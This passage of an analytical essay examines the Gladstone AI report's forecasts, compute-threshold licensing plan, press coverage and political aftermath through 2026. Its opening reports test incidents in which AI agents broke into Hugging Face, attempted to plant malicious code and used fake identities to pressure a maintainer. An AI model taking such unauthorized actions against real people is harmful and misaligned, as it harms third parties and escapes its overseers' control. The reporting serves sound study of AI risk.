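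Gladstone's forecast, which gave dates, was also fairly accurate. About 32 months after the survey, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which is close to the predicted AI that directs a swarm. The agents hacked a real company, although the damage was far from catastrophic. No malicious person was involved, but the same abilities would be useful to one. The test included a publicly released model, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop it from hacking. A thief with a copy of a model's weights could also run it without such filters.

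The evidence on shutdown is much weaker. Some agents knowingly ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. This is hard to reconcile with the simple prediction that each system will protect its own ability to finish its task, though it might fit a version in which the goal is the group's success. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents just waited or reported the problem on the message board. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

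Training is another, less theoretical explanation for the teamwork. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators could not say how much this mattered, because how the behavior arose in training was outside the investigation's scope. They also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warned that it made mistakes and might have been too charitable to the agents.

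Gladstone defines loss of control as a system escaping all human efforts to contain its impact. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet that definition, because the company locked the agents out within days, although OpenAI said the compromise of its own systems lasted longer. The incident doesn't test the claim about stolen weights. OpenAI restarted its large experiments on July 7, two days after it began a security investigation into an outage caused by earlier agents. That looks hasty, but it doesn't prove that the race with competitors was the reason.

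A second case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 10 of 122 test runs, its agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

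The tests were deliberately permissive. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, notes that the agents had internet access and that the institute had disabled the filters against cyber misuse. The results therefore show what the models may do without safeguards, but they do not measure how often customers would see such behavior.

Such incidents appear to be rare, at least where companies have looked for them. Anthropic searched its records after finding four other cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and the search found no further cases as severe.

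All of these break-ins happened during testing, which Harris and colleagues had rated a "moderate" risk, lower than release to the public. They had foreseen part of the problem, which is that testers have to give a model a chance to do something dangerous to find out whether it will.

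## The Gladstone plan for licensing and limiting AI training

The Gladstone team proposed much the same remedy for weaponization as for loss of control. Both dangers grow as models become more capable and more people get copies, so the team wanted the government to control who trains the largest models and what happens to the weights afterwards. They called this "defense in depth", a military term for overlapping barriers that still protect people if one fails. They admitted that some of the measures had no precedent.

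### The five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, which Harris and colleagues called lines of effort:

1. Interim safeguards, within one to three years. The executive branch sets up an "AI Observatory" to follow the field and a task force drawn from several agencies. It also imposes temporary safety rules on developers and tightens controls on chips and other parts of the supply chain.
2. Preparedness. Agencies train officials, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
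3. Research. The government pays for safety research, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and develops technical standards.
4. A permanent legal regime, after four years or more. Congress creates a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and passes a law on civil and criminal liability.
5. An international regime. The United States seeks a treaty, an International AI Agency to check that countries obey it, and a joint system with allies to control the supply of chips.

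The interim safeguards come first because Harris and colleagues feared that AI would advance faster than Congress could legislate. They wanted the temporary rules to closely resemble the later licensing regime, so a president would impose much of that regime years before Congress voted on it. A president's authority to do this was doubtful. The team listed four laws that might grant it, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but conceded that they might not apply. The fallback was to ask the labs to follow the rules voluntarily.

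The licensing agency would decide who could train and release models above a certain size. Developers would have a legal duty to guard their models' weights and prevent their systems from breaking into other people's computers. Defying an order to stop would be a crime. In an emergency, the agency could suspend a license or halt all frontier development, and companies could sue for their losses if the order turned out to be unjustified. According to TIME, the plan also recommends that authorities "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violators.

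### Breakout timelines

To decide how strict the limits should be, Harris and colleagues used a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model equal to the current state of the art from scratch. The phrase resembles "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a country needs to make enough material for a bomb.

The time depends on three quantities:

breakout time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

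A regulator first chooses a breakout time long enough for the government to notice and respond. The formula then gives the number of chips an untrusted actor may have. The plan's example was a breakout time of 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions.

The figures in this example are illustrative and are not Gladstone's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside researchers estimate it at about 2.1×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Suppose each chip performs 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024. Eighteen months is about 4.7×10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so one chip could perform about 1.9×10<sup>22</sup> operations in that time. Matching the GPT-4 estimate in eighteen months would therefore take roughly 1,100 chips.

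At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 1,100 chips would cost $33 million, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford. The limit would work only if sellers refused such buyers or somebody tracked the chips. Large companies were already far past the limit. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which at the same speed per chip could have trained GPT-4 in under two days if they could all work together.

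The method is useful because it bases the limit on a purpose, such as giving contingency planners enough warning. If they need only nine months, the regulator can allow twice as many chips. But the limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the compute required, and that estimate goes out of date.

### The example tiers

Harris and colleagues also gave an example of how an agency might sort models by training compute.

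| Tier | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10<sup>23</sup> | No license |
| 2 | 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer checks the model's score on the MMLU test |
| 3 | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, or a score of 70% on the MMLU | The developer needs a license and must protect the weights |
| 4 | Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Nobody may train the model for now |

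The MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, from law to medicine. The plan uses it to identify models that are unusually capable for the compute used to train them.

The outside estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at about twice the level where the ban begins. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year before the plan came out. Google's Gemini Ultra was also in the forbidden tier, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was in the licensed one. TIME described the example ban as starting just above GPT-4 and Gemini, which contradicts these estimates.

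Edouard Harris replied online that critics had misunderstood the numbers. He wrote that they were only examples, as stated in several places in the report. The team wanted to show how an agency could calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and any specific number might be out of date within months. Jeremie Harris similarly said in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* that the plan fixed the frameworks but left some details to depend on the state of AI when the government adopted them.

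The reply is accurate, since the executive summary says regulators should set their own thresholds. But the numbers still show how the team thought its method might reasonably be applied. Mowshowitz, who had questioned the interview evidence, answered that readers would treat any printed number as a proposal, so it was better to print the ones you would choose.

### Objections to the limits

Mowshowitz supported the tiers but thought their thresholds were far too low. He would have started the licensed tier no lower than 10<sup>25</sup> and more likely at 10<sup>26</sup>, and he considered 10<sup>27</sup> the lowest realistic threshold for a ban. With a ban at 10<sup>25</sup>, the government would have to either take GPT-4 off the market or give the few companies that already had such models a permanent monopoly. He also doubted that a leak of GPT-3.5's weights would do much harm. He was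 right that the example thresholds were too strict for 2024, because nobody had shown that GPT-4 was dangerous enough to justify outlawing it.

The lowest tier would also have covered many models. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counted 81 that were trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Seven of them were trained on images, audio or games instead of text, and a written exam is a poor measure of how dangerous such models are.

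The case for a low threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. A limit that is strict today will allow more dangerous models in a few years, and companies will resist any attempt to lower it. Harris and colleagues wanted the agency to be able to raise the limit if developers showed that the most advanced models were safe, and lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

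The Gladstone report acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually make compute limits impractical. Suppose the compute needed to match GPT-4 halves every year. An actor with 1,100 chips who needs 18 months today would need nine months a year from now and less than five months the year after. To keep the time at 18 months, the regulator would have to cut the allowance to about 550 chips and then to 275. Chips also get faster, which would shorten the time further. A legal limit would itself push developers to make training more efficient, since that would be the only way to build a better model without a license.

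Under the plan, the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. Harris and colleagues conceded that this might hurt the American AI industry and prove unworkable. It would be very hard to decide which research to block, because the same discovery that helps a terrorist train a model also makes ordinary software cheaper to run.

The legal research group LawAI listed two other ways compute thresholds go out of date. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), or let a finished model do more computing on each question. LawAI still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to rules based only on the developer's size, and it recommended making the thresholds quick and easy to update. This seems right. An agency can use a threshold to decide which models to examine first, but it can't assume that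 a model below the threshold is safe.

Another objection is that developers would leave the United States. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, asked TIME whether a ban on open weights would just move the open-source community to Europe. Mowshowitz thought the example thresholds would drive AI development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries, not China. The plan's treaty would solve this problem if enough countries joined, but the plan didn't explain why China would sign or what would happen if it refused. By 2026 China was a serious alternative supplier. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that in January of that year Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind the United States in frontier AI.

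A ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment. If the courts decided that weights or a model's outputs were protected speech, the government might have to prove that publication would create an imminent threat to national security. That would be difficult with a model whose dangers nobody had yet demonstrated, which is the kind of model Gladstone wanted to keep closed. A licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to the courts.

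Mowshowitz thought the plan left out the best argument against it, which is that governments regulate badly. He argued that interest groups rewrite careful proposals in Congress, officials apply them in unintended ways, and large companies learn to use the rules against smaller rivals. He still favored regulation because he thought doing nothing would be worse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 that any regulatory choke point would eventually become a political weapon for whichever administration inherited it.

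Allen told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a given size without "some kind of exogenous shock". At the time, the government used compute thresholds to decide who had to report to it, not who could train a model. Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier people would have called even a reporting threshold very unlikely.

### Reporting rules

When Gladstone delivered its plan, Executive Order 14110 already required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That threshold was ten times the level at which the plan's example tiers would have banned training. The reporting requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

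States then passed similar rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks that explain how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws resemble Gladstone's interim safeguards, but none of them requires developers to get permission to train a model.

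In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds, according to *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025). Rubin and colleagues expected the order to face legal obstacles. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the president also told his advisers to work with Congress on a single federal framework that would override state laws.

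### Chip controls

The United States was restricting chip exports to China before Gladstone wrote its plan. The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Framework. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, intended to control who could train powerful models. Operators of approved data centers in many countries also had to secure model weights, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

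This was the closest the government came to the supply-chain controls Gladstone wanted, but it was looser than the 18-month example. Orders of up to 1,700 advanced chips needed no license. At the speed assumed above, 1,700 chips could train GPT-4 in just under a year. The exemption made sense for trade, since most orders were that small, but a buyer could use it to get more chips than the breakout calculation allows.

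The Trump administration rescinded the AI diffusion framework in May 2025. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the framework had angered allies, and the new administration preferred to promote American AI abroad. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement rule but had not settled its form.

Gladstone had also suggested making export licenses depend on technology inside the chip that could reveal whether it was being used in a large training run. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up a more modest idea, checking where chips are. Location checks can expose smuggling, but they can't show what a chip is computing. Oliver Guest of the research group IAPS welcomed the idea but noted that the plan called only for "exploration".

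### Open weights

Federal policy on open weights went against Gladstone's advice. In 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with set thresholds, and restrict the models only if the risks became serious enough. It also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. The NTIA would let companies publish weights until evidence of danger appeared, but Gladstone's Edouard Harris argued that by then it would be too late to take them back.

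The 2025 Action Plan lets developers decide whether to release model weights and directs the government to support open models (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the administration argued that America had to lead in open models "founded on American values".

### Licensing

Federal policy on licensing changed several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

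On June 2 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some people involved had wanted to make the tests mandatory. David Sacks, an influential adviser who had left the White House, helped to keep them voluntary and limit the testing period to 30 days, a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute.

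Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on June 26, that it lifted the controls on June 30, and that Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

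OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that companies could hardly refuse such requests after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, which belongs to a different political camp, also called the supposedly voluntary program an involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

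The legal basis for the controls was weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export regulations a possible "strained fit", because it is unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The AI Diffusion Framework would have created an export category for model weights, but the administration had rescinded it a year earlier.

The episode gives some support to the warnings about regulatory failure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. The government acted after customers had started using the models, apparently because Amazon had reported a way around their safeguards. It had no formal test or threshold for deciding what was too dangerous. It was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether safety was the real motive. A supporter of Gladstone's plan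 could answer that these problems are a reason to create a proper agency, with published rules and a right of appeal. But an agency can be misused too, and the plan would have let a president impose interim rules before any law established that agency.

Gladstone wanted developers to get permission before training a large model, while the government stepped in at or after release. Chatham House noted that stepping in that late doesn't slow the development of more powerful models. It also doesn't prevent accidents during a lab's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

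Forlini (2026) reported that the government finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but refused to publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. They therefore could not tell whether it used a compute threshold.

On September 29 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment to control their models and hire outside auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalties for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. The vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry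 accord* (2026).

Allen's forecast has held up so far. Mythos and the break-ins that summer were roughly the kind of shocks he had in mind, and they made the government more willing to interfere with releases. But by December 2026 it had not legally limited the size of training runs, and Congress had not created the licensing agency Gladstone proposed.

### The international regime

Little has come of the proposed treaty. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but Chatham House described the American administration as preferring deals with individual countries to decisions made by all of them. In June, Anthropic had renewed its call for a global pause in AI development, which the administration would not accept. That month's export controls, which cut off allies as well as rivals, may have made cooperation harder still. Canada's prime minister, Mark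 Carney, cited them as a reason not to depend on a single supplier of AI.

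## How the Gladstone report was launched in the press

The State Department received Gladstone's action plan on February 26, 2024, and the public learned of it two weeks later. TIME obtained a copy in advance and published two articles by its correspondent Billy Perrigo on Monday, March 11, one on the plan and one on lab employees' private complaints. Gladstone announced the report with a video on its website and a thread on Twitter.

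Jeremie Harris spoke to CNN the next day, and the network's wire service carried Egan's story to local television stations' websites. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* credited TIME with obtaining the document. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, based *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* on the Fox Business article. The trade press followed. Claims Journal, which covers insurance, published *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) on March 13, and CDO Magazine, which is for data executives, published *AI Poses “Extinction Level” Threat, Needs Dedicated Agency* (2024) on March 19.

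A reporter with one day to cover a 247-page report has to rely on the summary and on earlier stories, so TIME's choice of quotations probably influenced later coverage strongly.

### The phrase "extinction-level threat"

Perrigo warned in his first sentence that AI could, in the worst case, cause an "extinction-level threat to the human species". That phrase doesn't appear in the executive summary or the main chapters of the 2023 survey, both of which mostly compare AI to weapons of mass destruction. In the summary, Harris and colleagues mention extinction only in the footnote that defines catastrophic risk.

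The phrase comes from the body of the action plan. Egan quotes it from the plan and treats the survey as a separate document. Ian Krietzberg of the financial news site TheStreet, who reviewed the whole plan for *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, also attributes it to the plan.

Writers who quoted the phrase disagreed about what the threat was. Egan applied it to the most advanced AI systems, and Krietzberg applied it to AI that remained unregulated. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt work on smarter-than-human AI, applied it only to loss of control. MIRI's reading, the narrowest, makes the most sense because it is hard to see how most of the weapons on Gladstone's list, such as disinformation campaigns, could kill everyone.

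The headlines were often stronger than the articles. TIME's was "U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI", followed by an attribution to a government-commissioned report. The headline left out "could" and "in the worst case", which Perrigo had put in his first sentence. CNN's headline kept "could", while CDO Magazine's stated without qualification that AI poses the threat. Claims Journal's full headline didn't mention extinction, but it described AI as creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction. Harris and colleagues had written of risks that were "WMD-like" or "WMD-enabling", which is a weaker claim because a model that helps someone make a pathogen enables a weapon but is not itself a weapon.

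The missing qualifications matter because "in the worst case" gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten and someone who put it at one in a million could both accept Perrigo's sentence. Egan's story contained figures about extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance within three decades and a survey in which 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. Neither figure came from Gladstone's interviews, but a hurried reader might have thought so.

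In a post on X, William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, accused TIME of predicting that open-source models would wipe out humanity, which he called a "very silly claim". TIME had reported no such prediction. Perrigo had described the proposed ban on open weights, and had written separately that AI in general might threaten the human species.

Perrigo and Egan also left out an important concession in their early coverage. Krietzberg found that, according to the plan, there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. Perrigo's second TIME article did quote Edouard Harris comparing AI development to surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and deciding to pull it again. But players of Russian roulette know the gun is loaded, while the danger of AI development was still in dispute.

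Unlike CNN, Krietzberg also reported that the lab experts' estimates of 4% to 20% came from only five to ten people, a number Harris later gave on X. Harris called the 20% figure somewhat anomalous but added that people working on the most advanced systems always gave higher numbers. With so few respondents, that pattern could depend on two or three people.

### From "commissioned" to "government report"

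The plan's first page has a disclaimer separating the authors' views from the government's. It is slightly firmer than the one on the 2023 survey, where Harris and colleagues wrote that their opinions "do not necessarily reflect" the department's. Perrigo quoted the plan's disclaimer in his fifth paragraph. The department didn't answer his requests for comment, but an official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report and stressed that the report did not represent the government's views.

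White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson praised President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the remarks CNN printed, she avoided saying whether the White House agreed with the report and did not address any of Gladstone's proposals.

Some headlines blurred the distinction between commissioning the report and writing or approving it. CNN's "State Dept.-commissioned" and Fox Business's "US-funded" were accurate. Hot Air's "Govt. Report" could suggest that officials had written it, and CDO Magazine's "US Govt Authorized Report" suggested that someone had approved the contents. Both of these articles correctly explained that the government had commissioned the study, so the error mainly affected people who read only the headline.

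Gladstone's own publicity may have contributed. In the announcement reproduced by beSpacific, the company called its work a "first-of-its-kind, government-wide Action Plan". It presumably meant a plan for many agencies to carry out, but someone unfamiliar with the project could think those agencies had already agreed to it.

Even people who followed AI policy could easily make this mistake. Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found it "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels". But only one bureau had commissioned the study, and it wanted help deciding whether to monitor AI at all. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, thought a government-backed report might help some newcomers take the arguments seriously.

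### How conservatives and outside experts reacted

Fox Business led with the danger of AI and the report's call for the government to act. Hot Air's columnist thought the proposed action was the bigger problem. He couldn't remember the last time a new federal agency had "solved much of anything", and he wouldn't trust three-quarters of the people in Washington to run a lemonade stand. He also raised a fair objection to the proposed treaty. He expected China and Russia to ignore any international rules that held them back, which would leave the United States limiting only itself.

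The columnist wasn't sure how dangerous AI was. He thought the report deserved attention, but wondered whether the alarm would turn out like the one over the Y2K bug, a date-handling fault that many people expected to crash computers on January 1, 2000. Few serious failures occurred, but programmers had spent years fixing the fault, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

He also attributed the warning about "human extinction" to Gladstone, saying these were "their words, not mine". The two words appear in the executive summary's footnote, but the sentence connecting them to an urgent need for government action was Fox Business's paraphrase.

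David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gave one of the more detailed assessments by an outside expert. TheStreet's headline summed up his view as "A lot of hype, but a good plan", which made him sound more confident in the plan than he was. He liked the proposal to protect the AI supply chain and saw value in all five lines of effort. But he doubted that laws could bring AI back under control, and thought the international rules would be among the hardest regulations to create.

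Bader thought AGI was a long way off because he saw false statements and bias in the chatbots of early 2024. He also wanted officials to keep working on more familiar problems, including deepfakes and biased algorithms. But he didn't dismiss the report's national security concerns, and he opposed shutting AI development down because it could also help with problems such as climate change. His answers show that someone could support much of the plan without expecting AGI soon. For example, protecting models better against theft is useful even if a stolen model is good only at hacking.

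Krietzberg's article also contained harsher comments, but some of them were not about Gladstone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, had said the year before that "There's no science in X risk" (the risk of human extinction). Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, had complained to The New Yorker about people who alternate between selling an AI utopia and predicting doom. Both were criticizing a wider movement, so their remarks don't show whether either of them had found a mistake in this report.

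Other critics responded to the launch itself. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but pointed to a post summing up his opinion. The post apparently attacked the interviews as unscientific, and one person replied that a Twitter poll would be more representative. This criticism of the percentages was reasonable, but a poll of strangers could not have shown how a particular lab protects its models.

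Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, drew attention to an old comment on the forum LessWrong in which Edouard Harris called the paperclip maximizer "a very deep and interesting question". The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and does so so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else. The comment shows that Harris was interested in extreme scenarios before he wrote the report, which is relevant to his claim of neutrality but not to whether the labs had poor security.

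Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the nonprofit Fairly Trained, called the report "extremely important" because it urged the government to act fast. TIME had included Greg Allen's forecast that the government was unlikely to adopt the proposed ban on large training runs.

### The authors' commercial interests

Gladstone earned its money by giving government employees technical briefings on AI, and it recommended in the plan that the government educate more officials about AI. Perrigo pointed this out in his first article. The company could profit from this recommendation, since an agency that followed it might hire Gladstone to teach its officials.

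The recommendation may still have been right. Harris and colleagues had argued in the survey that officials couldn't write good rules for AI without understanding how developers train it, and more than a third of the survey was a primer for nontechnical readers. Training for officials was also a small part of the plan, one of four actions under the second line of effort. An agency could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring another company or using its own staff.

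The larger financial interest is harder to remove, because a company that advises governments on AI danger will have more customers if governments believe the danger is serious, whatever its report recommends. Although this doesn't show that the authors exaggerated, it is a reason to have someone with no stake in the answer check their evidence, especially since much of it came from people they could not name.

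Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had asked Gladstone to be a "neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said that agencies commonly hire outsiders when they lack the expertise to study a fast-moving technology. He also said that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organizations with a vested interest in its conclusions. In a separate VentureBeat article on the plan, he said the founders had wanted to give the government advice independent of both big technology companies and groups with "ideological biases".

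The brothers also pointed to their start-up background. Their earlier AI company had gone through Y Combinator, a program for start-ups, when Sam Altman was running it. Jeremie Harris told TIME that they loved Silicon Valley's motto "Move fast and break things" but thought it stopped applying when the possible damage was so great. He argued that a catastrophe might also shut down AI research for everyone, so nobody would get its benefits.

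This background makes hostility to technology an unlikely motive. The concern about briefings remains, because people who like the AI industry can still profit from advising the government on its dangers. Gladstone's independence from outside donors doesn't resolve it, since the potential conflict came from the company's own customers. The founders had at least been open about their business, and their warnings predated the contract.

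### The super PAC

Mark Beall, the plan's third author, had a more visible political interest. On the day of publication he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Beall told VentureBeat it was the first AI safety super PAC he knew of. It aimed to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and to get legislation on it passed by the end of that year.

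Beall's co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked for the early Tea Party movement and on school choice. Beall stressed that the group was bipartisan. He said it had secured initial investments and planned to raise millions of dollars, but the group did not tell TIME what funding commitments it had.

Krietzberg wrote that Beall left Gladstone on the day the report came out, but TIME and VentureBeat indicate that he had left shortly before. In January, within weeks of the plan's delivery, he was still chief executive and was publicly campaigning for regulation. He called for safeguards "before we get an AI 9/11" in a post on X that month.

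Jeremie Harris said that Beall ran the PAC entirely independently and that Gladstone had no part in the timing of its launch. Beall could still have chosen the date to take advantage of the publicity. He connected the two projects, praising Gladstone's "academic paper" and adding that "now, the real work begins". There is no sign that State Department money went to the PAC. But readers had good reason to ask whether a co-author who was about to campaign for a law had given enough weight to the arguments against it, and the department's disclaimer did not settle that question.

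The PAC did not achieve its legislative goal, as Congress passed no major AI safety law in 2024. It is unclear how much money it raised or spent. According to a Federation of American Scientists biography, Beall later became president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, where he handles relations with Congress and the executive branch. The biography accurately describes the Gladstone plan as a report "for the State Department".

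By 2026 other groups were raising far more money for AI safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a bipartisan nonprofit tied to three PACs, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one supporting both. Anthropic, one of the labs Gladstone had wanted the government to license, gave the nonprofit $20 million.

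## What Congress did with the Gladstone report

Soon after the Gladstone plan came out, several members of Congress said its ideas sounded viable, according to SAN's *Senate chairman says Congress ‘hardly up to the challenge’ of regulating AI*. But the three senators it quoted talked mostly about obstacles. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he was no AI expert and that the committees responsible for AI lacked the knowledge to do the job. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, predicted that no AI bill would reach the Senate floor because the companies that own the technology had "bought and paid for" both parties. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, worried that the United States was falling behind in military AI and mentioned components that Ukrainians had found on the battlefield.

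Durbin's complaint is a good reason to commission studies, but a committee that knows little about AI will also struggle to tell a sound study from a weak one. Hawley's forecast was correct for frontier AI in 2024, but that doesn't prove his explanation, since Congress had more than 75 AI proposals before it and members had many different worries. Blumenthal's evidence was thin, because parts found in Russian weapons show that Russia uses such parts, not that it leads in AI. His worry also worked against the Gladstone plan, since a senator who thinks the country is behind has a reason to oppose limits on American training runs.

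### Licensing ideas before Gladstone

A sponsor's acknowledgment, copied wording, or a draft that changed after a briefing would be good evidence that a study influenced a bill. Resemblance between the study and the bill is not enough, as the history of licensing shows.

In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a framework under which an independent body would license AI developers and companies would be legally liable for harm. Two of Gladstone's main proposals, a licensing agency and legal liability, therefore had sponsors in both parties before the State Department received the plan. The Harris brothers and Beall had been briefing officials since 2021 and may have helped to spread these ideas, but there is no evidence that the two senators got the ideas from them.

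### The extreme-risk framework

Five weeks after the Gladstone report was released, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to the chamber's AI working group. Their plan covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations that were either general-purpose or intended for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work. Developers would notify an oversight body before training such a model, protect it from theft, and get a license before releasing it. A low-risk model might get a license for open release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would verify the identities of big customers and report them.

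This looks a lot like the Gladstone plan, but none of the letter's 28 footnotes cites Gladstone. The letter lists the State Department among the bodies that had warned about AI, and the footnote there cites a November 2023 report by the department's International Security Advisory Board. One footnote cites the NSCAI's final report.

The dates also make it unlikely that Gladstone's launch inspired the framework. Many of the footnotes give access dates of February 2024 or earlier, before the plan was public. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* quotes Romney as saying that he and his colleagues had worked on the framework for "the last several months". Gladstone could have briefed their staff privately during that time, but neither the letter nor the announcement mentions it.

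The proposals also differed greatly in substance. The senators' threshold was far higher than the one in Gladstone's example ban, and they required a license to release a model rather than to train one. They left open whether a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several agencies should be in charge.

They also left out loss of control. Their four "extreme risks" all involved people using AI to develop weapons. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for taking extreme risks seriously but urged them to cover systems that could cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well. If the senators had worked from the Gladstone plan, they would have had to discard loss of control, which was half of its case. They might have done so for political reasons, since colleagues who already feared terrorism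 would find weapons easier to believe in than AI that escapes human control. A simpler explanation is that they relied on the hearings and government assessments they cited, which were mostly about weapons.

The framework did lead to a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The influence is documented in this case because the sponsors said they based the bill on their framework, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

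### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

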